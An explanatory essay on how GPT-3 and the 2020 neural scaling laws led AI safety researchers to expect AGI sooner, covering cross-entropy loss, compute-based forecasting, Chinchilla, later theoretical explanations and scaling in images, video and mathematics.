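# How GPT-3 and neural scaling laws persuaded AI safety researchers to expect AGI sooner

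## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

In 2020 and 2021, some AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, came to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) years earlier than they had before. AGI means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, usually a probability distribution over years, and shortening a timeline means moving that distribution towards the present. The date matters to safety researchers because an early AGI would leave less time for their work and would probably resemble the systems companies already build, which makes those systems more worth studying.

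Two developments did the most to persuade AI safety researchers to expect AGI sooner. In May 2020 the AI company OpenAI described a language model called GPT-3. A few months earlier some of the same researchers had published scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict how well a language model will do at its training task from its size, the amount of text it trains on and the computation used to train it. Neither was a result about AGI, so the argument that better text prediction means earlier AGI depends on several more claims, and understanding them requires some technical terms.

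### How a language model learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, so the output is noise at first, and training sets them. Holden Karnofsky's layman's guide, *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes training as a massive amount of trial and error. The network produces an answer to an example, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely in similar cases.

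A language model's training examples are ordinary text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, with an average of about 1.4 tokens per English word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At every position in the text, the network takes in the tokens so far and outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary to come next. The training procedure then works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase or a small decrease would have made the actual next token more probable, and shifts the parameter slightly in that direction. Nobody has to label anything because the text already contains the next token, so developers can train these models on a large part of the internet.

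The score in this exercise is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. The loss on a single token is 0 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, 0.69 nats if it gave a probability of one half, and 4.6 nats if it gave one in a hundred. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats every time. Logarithms to base 2 give the same quantity in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

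Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss in nats. It is the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser as uncertain as the model is. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet. The natural logarithm of 20.5 is 3.02, so the loss was 3.02 nats, or 4.36 bits. The best earlier result under the same conditions was 35.8, or 3.58 nats. Perplexity therefore fell by more than 40% while loss fell by about 16%, so a small difference on a loss curve can mean a large difference in perplexity.

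No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, a model cannot work out a telephone number on a web page from the text before it. The part of the loss that comes from this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss. The rest, which a better model could still remove, is the reducible loss.

### Compute, and the size of GPT-3

Compute is the amount of arithmetic in a training run. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. A petaflop-day is 10^15 FLOP per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

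For language models of this kind there is a handy rule for the total. Running one token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (174.6 billion before rounding), and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. At six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, training took an estimated 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop-days. A machine running at one petaflop per second would have needed about ten years. The estimate leaves out the attention operation, which Brown and colleagues put at typically under 10% of the total.

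GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, the previous model in the series, which had 1.5 billion. The largest earlier model of the same dense type had 17 billion. Training GPT-3 took nearly ten times as much compute as the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google model that had been among the largest until then. Despite the increase in size, OpenAI kept GPT-2's architecture with only small modifications.

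A filtered crawl of the web supplied 60% of the training mix. The rest came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. Training used the Wikipedia text about three times over, but less than half of the filtered crawl. Three hundred billion tokens was rather little for a model of this size, since T5 had been trained on a trillion. Brown and colleagues chose this deliberately, following the scaling-law paper's advice on how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text.

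OpenAI also trained seven smaller models on the same number of tokens, the smallest with 125 million parameters. The eight models together matter more to the timelines argument than GPT-3 alone, because they show a trend across a factor of 1,400 in compute that people can extrapolate.

### The documents and their authors

The argument took shape in nine documents over fourteen months.

- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues, at OpenAI, published formulas for the loss of language models.
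- May 2020: Brown and colleagues, also at OpenAI, published the GPT-3 paper, whose main finding was that the model could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.
- May 2020: Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that began in his newsletter, argued that simple networks might reach AGI through scale. Branwen is a pseudonymous independent writer and researcher who publishes on his own website.
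- July 2020: Andy Jones, in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, argued that large companies could already pay for something far bigger than GPT-3. Jones was a machine learning researcher in London who turned to AI safety because of GPT-3.
- September 2020: Ajeya Cotra, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, estimated how much compute transformative AI would take, partly by comparison with the brain. Cotra was then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of AI safety (its name is now Coefficient Giving), and she has since joined METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems.
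- October 2020: Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found similar curves for images, video and mathematics.
- Late 2020: Lukas Finnveden, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, extended GPT-3's benchmark scores to larger models. Finnveden is an AI forecaster who has since checked his projections against several later models, GPT-4 among them.
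- February 2021: Danny Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how far training on text helps a model with program code.
- March 2021: Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, asked what developers could build with a trillion times more compute. Kokotajlo was then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing the worst outcomes from advanced AI.

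The OpenAI papers share many authors. According to the list of contributions in the GPT-3 paper, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the scaling-law work, first predicted that a giant language model would keep improving. GPT-3 was therefore partly a test of a prediction its makers had already written down. Few people outside the company saw it that way at first. Branwen recalled two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, that the paper had gone online "to no fanfare" and that many readers scoffed at the expense.

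### How a forecast from compute works

Several of these documents use compute to forecast when a given kind of AI will arrive. In this method, which Cotra worked out in most detail, the forecaster estimates how many FLOP it would take to train that AI, and how many FLOP a developer could afford in each future year. The second estimate depends on the price of computation and on how much money somebody is willing to spend on a single training run. The forecast is the first year in which a developer could afford enough FLOP to train the AI.

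As an example with invented numbers, suppose that AGI would take 10^30 FLOP, that the largest affordable run in 2020 was 10^24 (about three times GPT-3), and that the affordable amount grows tenfold every three years. The gap is six orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and would take eighteen years to close, so the largest affordable run would reach the requirement in 2038. It would do so in 2032 if the requirement were 10^28 instead, or if the requirement stayed at 10^30 but the affordable amount grew tenfold every two years.

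Nobody knows the requirement even to within a factor of a hundred, so forecasters use a probability distribution over it. In the example, a forecaster who thinks there is a 25% chance that 10^28 FLOP would be enough, and a 50% chance that 10^30 would be, gets a 25% chance of AGI by 2032 and a median of 2038. The distribution has to refer to the methods of a particular year, because better algorithms lower the requirement over time. Cotra estimated the compute training would need with 2020 methods, then projected how fast that figure would fall.

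A thought experiment about impossible amounts of compute could therefore affect forecasts of real dates. A reviewer took Kokotajlo to be assuming that a trillionfold increase might arrive soon, but Kokotajlo denied this in his reply to the *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*. He was concerned with the first part of the calculation, how much extra compute would be enough given what people knew in 2020. Anyone he persuaded to put more probability on the lower amounts would get earlier dates without changing their assumptions about hardware or money.

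Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a looser standard than AGI, because a set of narrower systems might transform the economy without any of them matching people across the full range of tasks. An AGI that nobody could afford to run, on the other hand, might not transform much. Writers in this debate often switch between the two terms, and the difference usually matters little when judging whether dates should come earlier.

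A larger weakness is the assumption that compute is what holds AI back. Karnofsky concedes that, however much compute is available, it may be very hard to give a system enough attempts in training at the tasks that matter, such as scientific research. He also lists reasons why the method's dates could be too late, for instance that someone may find a much cheaper way to train, and on balance he thinks they are more likely to be too late than too early. When Cotra released her own estimates, she described them as "very much in flux".

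### The inference in five steps

Put together, the case for earlier AGI runs as follows.

1. The loss of a neural network falls predictably as its size, its training data and its training compute grow.
2. As the loss falls, the model becomes able to do more things that people care about.
3. Developers can afford training runs far larger than GPT-3's.
4. The scale at which such a model would amount to AGI lies within the range they can afford, now or fairly soon.
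5. AGI will therefore probably come sooner than people expected who had not counted on scale.

The claim about loss rests on direct measurement. Loss followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the compute by a fixed factor always multiplied the loss by another fixed factor. GPT-3 extended this trend by two orders of magnitude with little sign of bending. Even Branwen, who was sympathetic to scaling, had thought the curve might flatten by about 100 billion parameters. Everyone in the debate was still extrapolating, and a measured trend can stop outside the range of the measurements.

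It is less obvious that ability improves as loss falls. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with arithmetic or scientific reasoning, so a model could lower it by getting better at the quirks of web pages. Brown and colleagues raise this worry and respond that their models with lower loss also did better on a broad range of language tasks. That is good evidence for the tasks they tested, but much weaker evidence about planning a research project over several months, which nobody in 2020 could usefully test on these models.

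The financial part of the argument was the easiest to make, because prices and budgets were largely public. Jones borrowed the word "overhang" for the situation he feared, in which the hardware and funds for a far more powerful system already exist but nobody has used them because nobody has realised that doing so would work.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which has the least support. Nobody had trained an AGI, so nobody could measure what training one requires, and the estimates came from analogies with the brain and from trying to imagine what huge amounts of compute would make possible. The step also depends on what Branwen calls the scaling hypothesis, the idea that simple neural networks become generally intelligent once they are large enough and have trained on enough varied data. If the hypothesis is false and AGI needs something that scale does not supply, AGI could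 still be a long way off even if loss kept falling, test scores kept rising, and companies spent as much as Jones thought they might.

How much all this should change a person's mind depends on what they believed before. Someone who thought in 2019 that AGI would need several unknown breakthroughs had more to reconsider than someone who already believed in scaling and had seen a prediction come true. The response was uneven even among people inclined to take the argument seriously. Jones wrote in the comments under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, nine months after he posted it, that he had mistaken his own reaction to GPT-3 for a typical one and knew of no one else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it.

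## Language-model loss that falls along a power law

The claim that loss falls predictably with scale goes back to experiments that Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020. They studied how a language model's ability to predict text depends on its design, its size, the amount of training text and the amount of computation. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, about as many as GPT-2. They used training samples of 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages and measured loss on pages kept out of training.

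Design mattered little. With the number of parameters held fixed, a very wide network of six layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer layout. Size, text and compute mattered a great deal, and for each of them the loss L followed a power law:

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, for N parameters

L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, for D training tokens

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, for C petaflop-days of compute

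To measure the effect of model size, Kaplan and colleagues trained every model on all the text until its loss had nearly stopped falling. To measure the effect of the amount of text, they trained one 36-layer model on smaller and smaller samples, ending each run when the loss on held-back text stopped improving. Compute is harder to isolate, because a developer can use the same amount to train a small model for a long time or a large one briefly. The researchers therefore looked for the model size that reached the lowest loss with each amount of compute. They also corrected for the compute they had wasted by processing the same number of tokens between parameter updates in every run.

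The large constants depend on how the software splits text into tokens and have no meaning of their own. Forecasters need the exponents, which are easier to understand as percentages.

| Quantity increased | Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times more | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
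| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |

The last row has the smallest exponent because the compute is split between a larger model and more text. The formulas for parameters and tokens each hold only when the other resources are plentiful.

The formula relating loss to compute fitted runs across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Kaplan and colleagues excluded single-layer networks from the fit, and a formula combining model size and amount of training text fitted poorly on the smallest samples. At the large end, which matters for extrapolation, they saw "no signs of deviation" from the trend. Although the models were trained only on pages linked from Reddit, their loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with their loss on web pages.

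### GPT-3 on the same line

Brown and colleagues extended the line by plotting the loss of their eight models against compute, together with six tiny ones that had as few as 100,000 parameters. Branwen writes out their curve in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, with C again in petaflop-days:

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

Kaplan and colleagues' compute formula can be rearranged as 2.66 × C^−0.050. For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop-days, it gives a loss of 1.76 nats, and the newer formula gives 1.73. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the two teams measured loss on different held-out text, but it is hard to attribute all of it to luck. The older formula came from runs about a hundred times smaller.

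Before GPT-3, one group of researchers concluded that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". They cited LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage. Doubling the size of the largest models, from 8 to 17 billion parameters, had raised accuracy on it by only 1.5 percentage points. GPT-3 then raised the best score from 68% to 76% without any examples in its prompt. That is about 2.4 points for each doubling of parameters, so the gain per doubling had not shrunk, at least on this test.

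### Why the straight line changed Branwen's mind

Branwen had expected the curve to flatten by about 100 billion parameters because he thought the results from T5, Turing-NLG and other large models of 2019 and early 2020 showed it starting to bend. When GPT-3's loss matched the trend from smaller models, he concluded that models with trillions of parameters would be possible to build and useful.

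The line persuaded him that AGI was closer only because he combined it with an older idea, which he calls the pretraining thesis. The thesis is that predicting text well enough requires understanding what the text is about. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on raw text.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* follows a model through training to show why. A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to around 5 bits, learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together brings it below 3. Near 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense. The remaining improvements come from patterns that are rare and hard to learn. If a sentence says that Janelle ate some ice cream, a model that always continues with "she" has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character lower than one that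 guesses between "he" and "she". Remembering ten sentences later that a character has died lowers the loss by much less. To achieve the last small reductions in loss, a model would have to reason about causes and about what people want, so its abilities could rise quickly while its loss falls slowly.

Branwen had known this argument for years but had not believed it. Many algorithms can solve every problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. He also thought that the signal from reasoning might be so faint in ordinary text that no existing collection would be large enough, or that networks might go on absorbing facts and turns of phrase without learning anything deeper. GPT-3 convinced him that these obstacles were not there, and he accepted what he calls the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, which holds that more sophisticated behaviour emerges with size because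 it becomes the easiest way to predict everything in the data. A small network with little data does best by memorising. Once the training text contains enough sums, a table of memorised answers takes up more room than a procedure for addition, and training then favours the procedure.

He contrasted this with a weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In the weak version, AGI needs a series of separate algorithms, and researchers can scale up each one only after inventing it. That could easily take another decade or two, while in the strong version AGI mostly needs money and computers. Much of the disagreement over timelines in 2020 depended on which version people believed.

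The unbent curve addresses one of Branwen's old doubts better than the other. It is strong evidence that loss does not stall before 175 billion parameters, but little evidence about whether the model has learned more than surface patterns. On that question Branwen relied on what GPT-3 could do, especially its ability to learn new tasks from examples in the prompt. He acknowledged that, as far as he knew, nobody had predicted quantitatively when such abilities would appear, and nobody could say what the next reduction in loss would bring.

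### Whether GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss

Branwen wrote in his essay that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73, but the 3.3 needs correcting because it is in bits and the 1.73 is in nats. He got the 3.3 by reading a perplexity of about 10 off a graph in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, and taking the logarithm to base 2, which gives 3.32 bits. The 1.73 comes from the GPT-3 formula, which gives loss in nats.

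The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, and Kaplan and colleagues' formula for size also gives 2.30 nats for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Measured in the same unit, the loss therefore fell by about a quarter, from 2.30 to 1.73 nats (3.32 to 2.50 bits). This comparison is approximate because the two models were tested on different held-out text. The 16% fall on the Penn Treebank, mentioned earlier, compares them on the same text.

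Branwen's argument largely survives the error in units. He had asked what a further fall of about 30% in loss would bring, given how much a 50% fall had already brought. By the GPT-3 formula, a thousand times more compute would lower the loss to 1.24 nats, 28% below GPT-3's. With the units corrected, the fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was no larger than this next one, so anybody impressed by GPT-3 had reason to expect at least as much again. The corrected figure also shows that loss was falling more slowly than Branwen suggested, and that each step took far more compute.

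### Straight lines and diminishing returns

Readers of the same graphs have disagreed about whether the graphs show diminishing returns. Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had not run into any. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that returns diminish with scale, because the trends are power laws.

They mean different things by the word. The graphs have logarithmic axes, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 petaflop-days takes up as much room as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. A power law is a straight line on such axes. Its straightness means that every tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the loss, about 11%, and that this share is not shrinking. That is what Branwen had in mind, and it was news, because a bend would have meant that the share was shrinking. But each tenfold increase costs ten times as much as the one before. The GPT-3 formula gives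 these figures:

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss (nats) | Fall since previous row | Extra compute for it (petaflop-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | | |
| 100 | 2.06 | 0.24 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 1.84 | 0.22 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 1.65 | 0.19 | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.48 | 0.17 | 90,000 |

GPT-3 falls between the third and fourth rows. Reaching the last row would take about 26 times GPT-3's compute and lower the loss by 0.25 nats.

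The philosopher Toby Ord emphasised how much compute it takes to lower the loss in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The axes in Kaplan and colleagues' graphs are scaled to fit the data, so each line runs from one corner to the other however slowly the loss falls. The compute axis spans many orders of magnitude, while the loss axis spans about half of one. Lowering the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times more compute.

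Ord also defines accuracy as one divided by the loss and finds that the compute a developer needs grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th and the amount of text as the 11th. Computer scientists begin to worry about a method when the resources it needs grow faster than the third power. In an interview with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, he called it "a pretty bad scaling relationship". Halving the loss a second time would take another factor of a million in compute, and he thought a third halving was probably out of reach.

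His result depends on his choice to measure accuracy by loss. By the same formula, halving GPT-3's perplexity instead would still take about 40,000 times more compute, but that is about a fiftieth of the factor for halving its loss. Neither factor measures how valuable better prediction is. If the pretraining thesis is right, the value lies in the last few hundredths of a nat, and a measure that treats all reductions alike misses it.

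Ord describes the laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", but he does not conclude that the people who bet on scaling were foolish. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both at OpenAI when it built GPT-3, saw that a big company could still afford a run thousands of times larger than any before it, and that the result might be a system able to do much of the world's work.

For AI timelines, the predictability of the power law matters more than its diminishing returns, since forecasters who work from compute already reckon in orders of magnitude. Ord cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, that training compute has grown about fourfold a year and that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these amount to a twelvefold annual gain, which lowers the loss by about 12% a year at an exponent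 of 0.05. If compute stopped growing and only the algorithms kept improving, the loss would fall by about 5% a year. Ord points out that better algorithms shift the line down without changing its slope. The diminishing returns are therefore a reason to doubt forecasts that extend the trend beyond the point where spending can keep multiplying, but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts for the years before that.

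### The unknown floor

In 2020 nobody knew how large the irreducible loss of language was. Kaplan and colleagues found a hint in their own formulas, two of which contradict each other when extrapolated far enough. Under their method for using compute efficiently, the amount of training text grows slowly with compute C, roughly as C^0.26. The formula relating loss to the amount of text then limits how low the loss can go, and that limit falls only as about C^−0.03. The formula relating loss to compute has the loss falling faster, as C^−0.05, so the predicted loss eventually drops below the limit and one of the formulas has to fail.

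"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (January 2020) estimated that its power laws for data and compute would contradict each other at about 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. It suggested that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in the text, which would make 1.7 nats roughly the irreducible loss of language. It described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later OpenAI published GPT-3, trained with 3,640 petaflop-days of compute to a loss of about 1.73.

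Given the wide error bars, GPT-3 was close to the scale at which OpenAI's formulas were expected to break down, yet the loss curve had hardly bent. This made it a harder test than it appears on the graph. But the 2020 evidence ended at about the scale where the formulas came into doubt, so a sceptic could fairly say that loss might level off with the next model.

Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argued that models still had a gap to close. But Kaplan and colleagues count 4.3 characters per token in their web text, so a loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 0.58 bits per character, already better than his human figure. Claude Shannon's 1951 experiments, in which people guessed the next letter, gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits. GPT-3 made mistakes that no educated reader would make, so either people are bad at turning what they know into letter-by-letter guesses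 or the texts are too different to compare. In both cases, the human figure did not show how much further the loss could fall.

The floor also affects the dispute over diminishing returns. Kaplan and colleagues imagine adding random tokens to every passage, which would raise every model's loss by the same amount. The percentage improvements would then look smaller although the models had not changed. They suggest that the distance above the floor is the more meaningful measure, and that a small cut in it might be a large gain in quality. Later researchers fitted curves with a constant term for the floor, which makes the exponents larger. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, find that leaving the constant out can make an exponent look less than half its true size. The 2020 formula therefore does imply that halving the loss takes a million times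 more compute, but that figure is a poor guide to how fast the removable part of the loss shrinks.

### Chinchilla

The 2020 paper's practical advice held up worse than the rest of it. According to Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with ten times more compute should build a model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. GPT-3, built on this advice, had fewer than two training tokens per parameter.

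In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this was a mistake, and that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. They trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's own Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had used about the same compute. In *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) write that this work showed many large models had been trained on too little data.

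Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the researchers counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding, the table that converts each token into numbers for the network to work on. The embedding makes up a larger share of a small model than of a large one, so leaving it out understates the size of small models the most. The best model size then appears to grow faster with compute than it does. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the gap between the two recipes by counting parameters both ways.

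The correction gave reasons to expect AGI both sooner and later. GPT-3 had used its compute inefficiently, so a developer could reach a given loss with less compute than the 2020 scaling law implied. But large runs would need much more text. A run with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would need about 2 trillion tokens under the old recipe and about 32 trillion under Chinchilla's. Text of decent quality is limited, and the studies that Sengupta and colleagues survey found that models keep learning well for about four passes over the same text but gain almost nothing after sixteen.

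The episode also shows that a line can fit the data well without being the best one available. The 2020 line showed no sign of deviation over eight orders of magnitude, yet a better one existed.

### Looking for a theory

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their formulas, and that without one it was hard to tell when to trust them. They compared their results to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules, and hoped that somebody would find the underlying theory. Such a theory could give people a reason to expect the trend to continue when they extrapolate it by three or more orders of magnitude.

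By 2026, researchers could partly explain why loss falls as a power law in the amount of training text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that words influence later words, and that this influence fades with distance. In a finite sample, chance coincidences hide the weakest of these links. The noise from chance shrinks as one over the square root of P, where P is the number of training tokens, so more text lets a model detect links over longer distances. If the strength of the links falls with distance n as n^−β, the longest usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). Longer context makes the next token easier to predict, and the uncertainty that remains above the floor falls as n^−γ. Together, these two relations imply that the loss above the floor falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

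The formula has no free parameters. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated β and γ for collections of short stories and Wikipedia articles, trained transformers on both from scratch, and found slopes close to the predicted ones. Counting cannot yield γ for long passages, so they estimated it from the losses of trained models, which means the prediction does not come from the text alone. The theory also covers only the case where text is the bottleneck, so the compute exponent of 0.05, on which the forecasts depend, is still only a measurement.

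Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether the power law comes from language at all. They trained small transformers on random walks, sequences that hop from point to point on a randomly wired network of about 8,000 points. These sequences contain no power laws and nothing like meaning. The loss still fell along a power law as the models and the data grew, and the fits were about as good as those for language. This makes the regular line for language less surprising and gives some reason to expect it to continue. It also weakens the line as evidence about AGI, since a transformer can follow the same kind of curve while learning a table of random hops.

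No explanation yet covers model size, training text and compute together. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derive exact formulas for a toy model that predicts each word from the previous one. They write that first-principles explanations "remain limited even in simple settings".

### Pretraining returns since 2024

Since late 2024, researchers have debated whether even larger pretraining runs are worth their cost. Sutskever, a leading proponent of scaling, told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery". The essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes the remark and argues that it is too early to declare model scaling dead.

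CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. A billion-dollar model would reach about 80% and a trillion-dollar one 90%. Some of this flattening would occur with any model, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. CSET adds that record pass rates were already above these figures because people had found better ways of using existing models.

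Developers now use a large share of compute for two activities that the 2020 formulas did not cover. One is reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. The other is reasoning at run time, in which the model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, used both extensively. OpenAI published charts in which o1's score on a hard mathematics contest for secondary-school students rose steadily with either kind of compute.

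These charts also have a logarithmic axis for compute, and Forethought's essay makes the same complaint about them. Here Ord thinks the returns are worse than in pretraining, because the compute required grows exponentially with accuracy. But on a chart that spans only one or two orders of magnitude of compute, that relationship is hard to distinguish from a power law with a small exponent.

One clear advantage of run-time compute is that a developer can choose where to use it. Sengupta and colleagues report studies in which systems cut total compute by a factor of four, with no loss of quality, by giving more to hard questions and less to easy ones. In some of these studies, small models with a good search procedure beat much larger ones.

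None of these critics reports that pretraining loss has stopped following the power law. Ord accepts that the trend has held over many orders of magnitude, but objects that each one brings little improvement. Models kept improving quickly through 2025 and 2026, but companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to say how much of the gain came from larger pretraining runs, which complicates forecasts based on training compute alone. The shift to run-time compute may mean the end of an era for AI governance, according to a summary of Ord's work in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a February 2026 forum page where he answered readers' questions. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for reasoning with every question, so a system could be affordable to train and still too expensive to use widely.

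## The same curves in images, video and mathematics

Kaplan and colleagues had measured only text, so a reader in early 2020 could accept their power laws but think they applied only to language. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of safety research edited by Rohin Shah, expected language models to keep improving with scale but was wary of concluding anything about AGI, or even about other branches of AI. He wanted to know whether similar results held in vision, audio or reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) tested vision and mathematics, but not audio or reinforcement learning.

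### One network, several kinds of data

A transformer predicts the next token whatever the tokens stand for, so the method needed little change. For images, Henighan and colleagues shrank about 100 million pictures from the web to 8×8, 16×16 or 32×32 pixels and wrote each one out row by row as numbers from 0 to 255 for the brightness of red, green and blue in each pixel. A 32×32 image becomes a sequence of 3,072 tokens, and the model predicts each number from all those before it.

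The video data were 700,000 clips totaling about 100 hours, or about half a second per clip. A separate network compressed each frame into 256 tokens, so sixteen frames made a sequence of 4,096. Other models learned from 32×32 images joined to their captions.

A program generated the mathematics problems, which covered algebra, arithmetic, calculus, probability and other topics at an adjustable level of difficulty. The model read them character by character, and only the characters of the answer counted towards the loss. Henighan and colleagues chose mathematics because it looked like a different sort of task. A sum has one right answer that takes a procedure to find, whereas half a photograph can be completed in many plausible ways.

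The new models had between about 10,000 and 3 billion parameters. For language, the researchers reused results from the GPT-3 models, the largest of which was more than fifty times bigger than any model they trained on other data.

### The floor and the distance above it

One formula fitted every kind of data:

L(x) = L∞ + (x0 / x)^α

Here x is the number of parameters, the training compute or the amount of data, and x0 and α are constants fitted separately for each kind. L∞ is the irreducible loss, and the power-law term is the reducible loss.

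Both terms have a meaning in information theory. If the data are tosses of a fair coin, the best possible predictor gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, and its loss is 0.69 nats per toss. That is the entropy of the data, the coin's inherent unpredictability. A model that always gives heads a probability of 90% has an average loss of 1.20 nats. The extra 0.51 nats come from its wrong probabilities and are called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Henighan and colleagues identify L∞ with the entropy of the data and the power-law term with the model's remaining error. This assumes that a transformer with unlimited data, size and compute would match the data distribution exactly. If it would not, L∞ also includes the error from whatever transformers cannot learn.

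A graph of the total loss can look almost flat while the reducible part is still falling by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute. For 32×32 images the formula for the loss is 2.21 + (C / (3.6 × 10^−9))^−0.10, with C in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day gives a loss of 2.35 nats per token, of which only 0.14 is reducible. A thousand times more compute would halve the reducible part but lower the total by just 3%.

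The exponent α fixes how much compute it takes to halve the reducible loss, which is a factor of 2^(1/α).

| Data | Floor (nats per token) | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 38 times |
| Mathematics, harder problems than in training | 0.14 | 0.17 | 59 times |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | 76 times |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 141 times |
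| Images, 32×32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 1,000 times |
| Language | none fitted | 0.048 | nearly 2 million times, for the whole loss |

The figure for language is not comparable with the others. Even with GPT-3's results, Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy of language, so they fitted a curve without a floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove. Two million is therefore the factor by which compute must grow to halve the entire loss, including any floor. No amount of compute would halve the entire loss on 32×32 images, because nearly all of it is floor.

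Any floor under the language curve would reduce the factor by which compute must grow to halve the remaining loss. If 1 nat of GPT-3's 1.73 were irreducible (an invented number), the slope of the curve at GPT-3 would correspond to an exponent of about 0.11 for the other 0.73 nats. Halving those would take about 440 times more compute, which is less than 32×32 images need. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post written two months after the Chinchilla paper, points out that DeepMind's formula for language contains a large constant and a substantially larger exponent than Kaplan and colleagues had found.

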